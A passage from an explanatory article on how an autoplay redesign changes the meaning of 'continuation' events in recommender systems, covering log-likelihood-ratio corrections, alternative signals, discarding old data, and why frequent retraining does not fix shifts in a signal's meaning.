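Normalising the ratings is even simpler but corrects less. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that researchers do this when they combine datasets with different scales, which keeps all the ratings in their original order. Normalising can put a ten-point scale and a five-star scale on the same range, but it cannot turn a judgment of a film's quality into a judgment of how much someone enjoyed it.

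### Weighing each event by its evidence

A more complete correction replaces each raw event with the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The result is positive if the event is evidence that the viewer liked the episode, negative if it is evidence that they did not, and zero if it is not evidence either way.

| Event | Play button | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 | ln(95 ÷ 70) = 0.31 |
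| Stopping | ln(20 ÷ 80) = −1.39 | ln(5 ÷ 30) = −1.79 |

To estimate the chance that one viewer liked the episode, the team adds the event's value to the log-odds before the event. When 60% of viewers like the episode, the starting log-odds are ln(1.5), or 0.41. A continuation under autoplay raises them to 0.71, which is a 67% chance that the viewer liked it. A stop lowers them to −1.39, or a 20% chance.

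These values should not simply be averaged to compare whole episodes. An episode that 60% of viewers like would average 0.17 with a play button and −0.01 with autoplay, although it is equally popular in both cases. For that comparison, the team should work backwards from the continuation rate:

share who liked it = (continuation rate − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

With autoplay, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (0.95 − 0.70), or 60%, for this episode. In the earlier comparison, an episode that only 300 of 1,000 viewers liked had more continuations than this one, 775 to 560, because only the less popular episode had autoplay. The formula estimates that 30% of viewers liked that episode and 60% liked this one, which ranks them correctly.

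The correction removes the bias but can't restore the information lost through autoplay. Because *a* and *b* are closer together with autoplay, the same noise in the continuation rate causes a larger error in the estimate of an episode's popularity. Even if the team knew *a* and *b* exactly, it would need about three times as many viewers with autoplay as with a play button to get an equally precise estimate.

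Adding the log ratios of several signals is correct only if, among people who value an item equally, taking one action does not make another more likely. Milli and colleagues tried a model that made this assumption for every action on Twitter, and almost all the probabilities it produced were negative, which is impossible. Their final model allowed for links between actions, such as having to open a notification before replying to it. It estimated the chance that a user valued a notification at 77% if they had watched a video and 93% if they had replied.

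### Other signals and old data

A team may prefer to replace a weakened signal with one that requires more intent, as Facebook did when it began counting taps for sound and full screen. But an estimate from the new signal can be less accurate if few people produce it, even when each event is stronger evidence. If 10% of viewers who like an episode save the series to a list, compared with 1% of those who don't, a save is much stronger evidence than a continuation under autoplay, with a log ratio of 2.30 instead of 0.31. However, only 64 of the 1,000 viewers would save the series, so an estimate of its popularity from saves would have nearly twice the error of one from corrected continuations.

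Saves would also overrepresent people who like making lists. The company would still have to check what the new signal means, because that can change too, as it probably did for Facebook's sound signal when videos started playing with sound. Where possible, it is better to use such a signal alongside existing ones than to rely on it alone.

Discarding all data from before the redesign needs no survey and hardly any work, but it can be the most wasteful choice. In the autoplay example, it would throw away continuations worth 1.39 each and keep those worth 0.31. The loss is greatest for rarely watched titles and occasional users, which may have little new data for months. Koren predicted Netflix ratings best when he gave old ratings their full weight. Discarding data makes more sense when nobody knows which screen produced it, or when the old signal was nearly worthless. Even then, the team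 has to find out what the new events mean.

Sculley and colleagues advise against stacking small correction models on top of one another, because each then depends on the errors of the one below it. They suggest giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of a separate model. They also warn that changing one input can change the best weights for all the others. After correcting continuations, a team would therefore need to check the weights its recommender gives to likes and shares.

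### Why frequent retraining is not enough

Modern recommenders retrain constantly, which arguably makes it unnecessary to detect and correct changes in meaning separately. The coding assistant Cursor updates its Composer model about every five hours. Within days of a redesign, a model could be learning only from events recorded after it, and its predictions would be accurate again.

After retraining on the new event, the model in the example correctly predicts that 85% of viewers will continue. But its training data contain no information that a continuation now raises the chance that a viewer liked the episode to only 67%, rather than 86% as before. Retraining also makes this problem harder to notice, because it stops the alarm that compares predictions with outcomes from going off.

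The objection holds in one simple case. Better-liked episodes still come first if every episode has autoplay, autoplay affects all viewers and episodes in the same way, and the recommender ranks by continuations alone. The two invented episodes would have continuation rates of 85% and 77.5%, which is the right order.

Real recommenders usually combine several predictions, and when they do, a redesign can change the ranking. The better-liked episode leads on continuations by 0.18 (18 percentage points) with a play button and by 0.075 with autoplay. Suppose the other episode leads by 0.10 on the rest of the score, perhaps because people share it more. The better-liked episode would then rank first before the redesign and second after it, even though viewers' opinions of both episodes haven't changed and every prediction is accurate. If autoplay runs only on some titles, or only for adults,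 even a ranking by continuations alone can go wrong.

Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may stop working when a model learns from new data. If a service recommends any episode with a predicted continuation rate of at least 70%, autoplay could raise the rate enough for an episode that nobody likes to qualify. They suggest learning thresholds from data not used to train the model, but this wouldn't help if that data also consisted of continuations.

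Retraining can correct a shift in meaning if the model learns from an anchor measure. Milli and colleagues propose re-estimating their model regularly to do this, provided the anchor and the links between actions stay stable. Meta's survey model could adapt similarly, since it learns how the main recommender's predictions of users' actions relate to survey answers. If long watches became weaker evidence of interest, the model would learn from new answers to give them less weight, although this might take a while with so few answers.

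Results from YouTube Shorts also suggest that a model can predict an event less well and still serve viewers better. Chang and colleagues' model was slightly worse than its predecessor at predicting whether people would finish a video, scoring 0.672 instead of 0.690 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But it raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% in a 14-day A/B test. A team that compared the two models only on predicting completed views would have kept the old one. The gain can't be credited to any one correction, because the new model differed in several ways and the researchers do not say how YouTube measures enjoyment.
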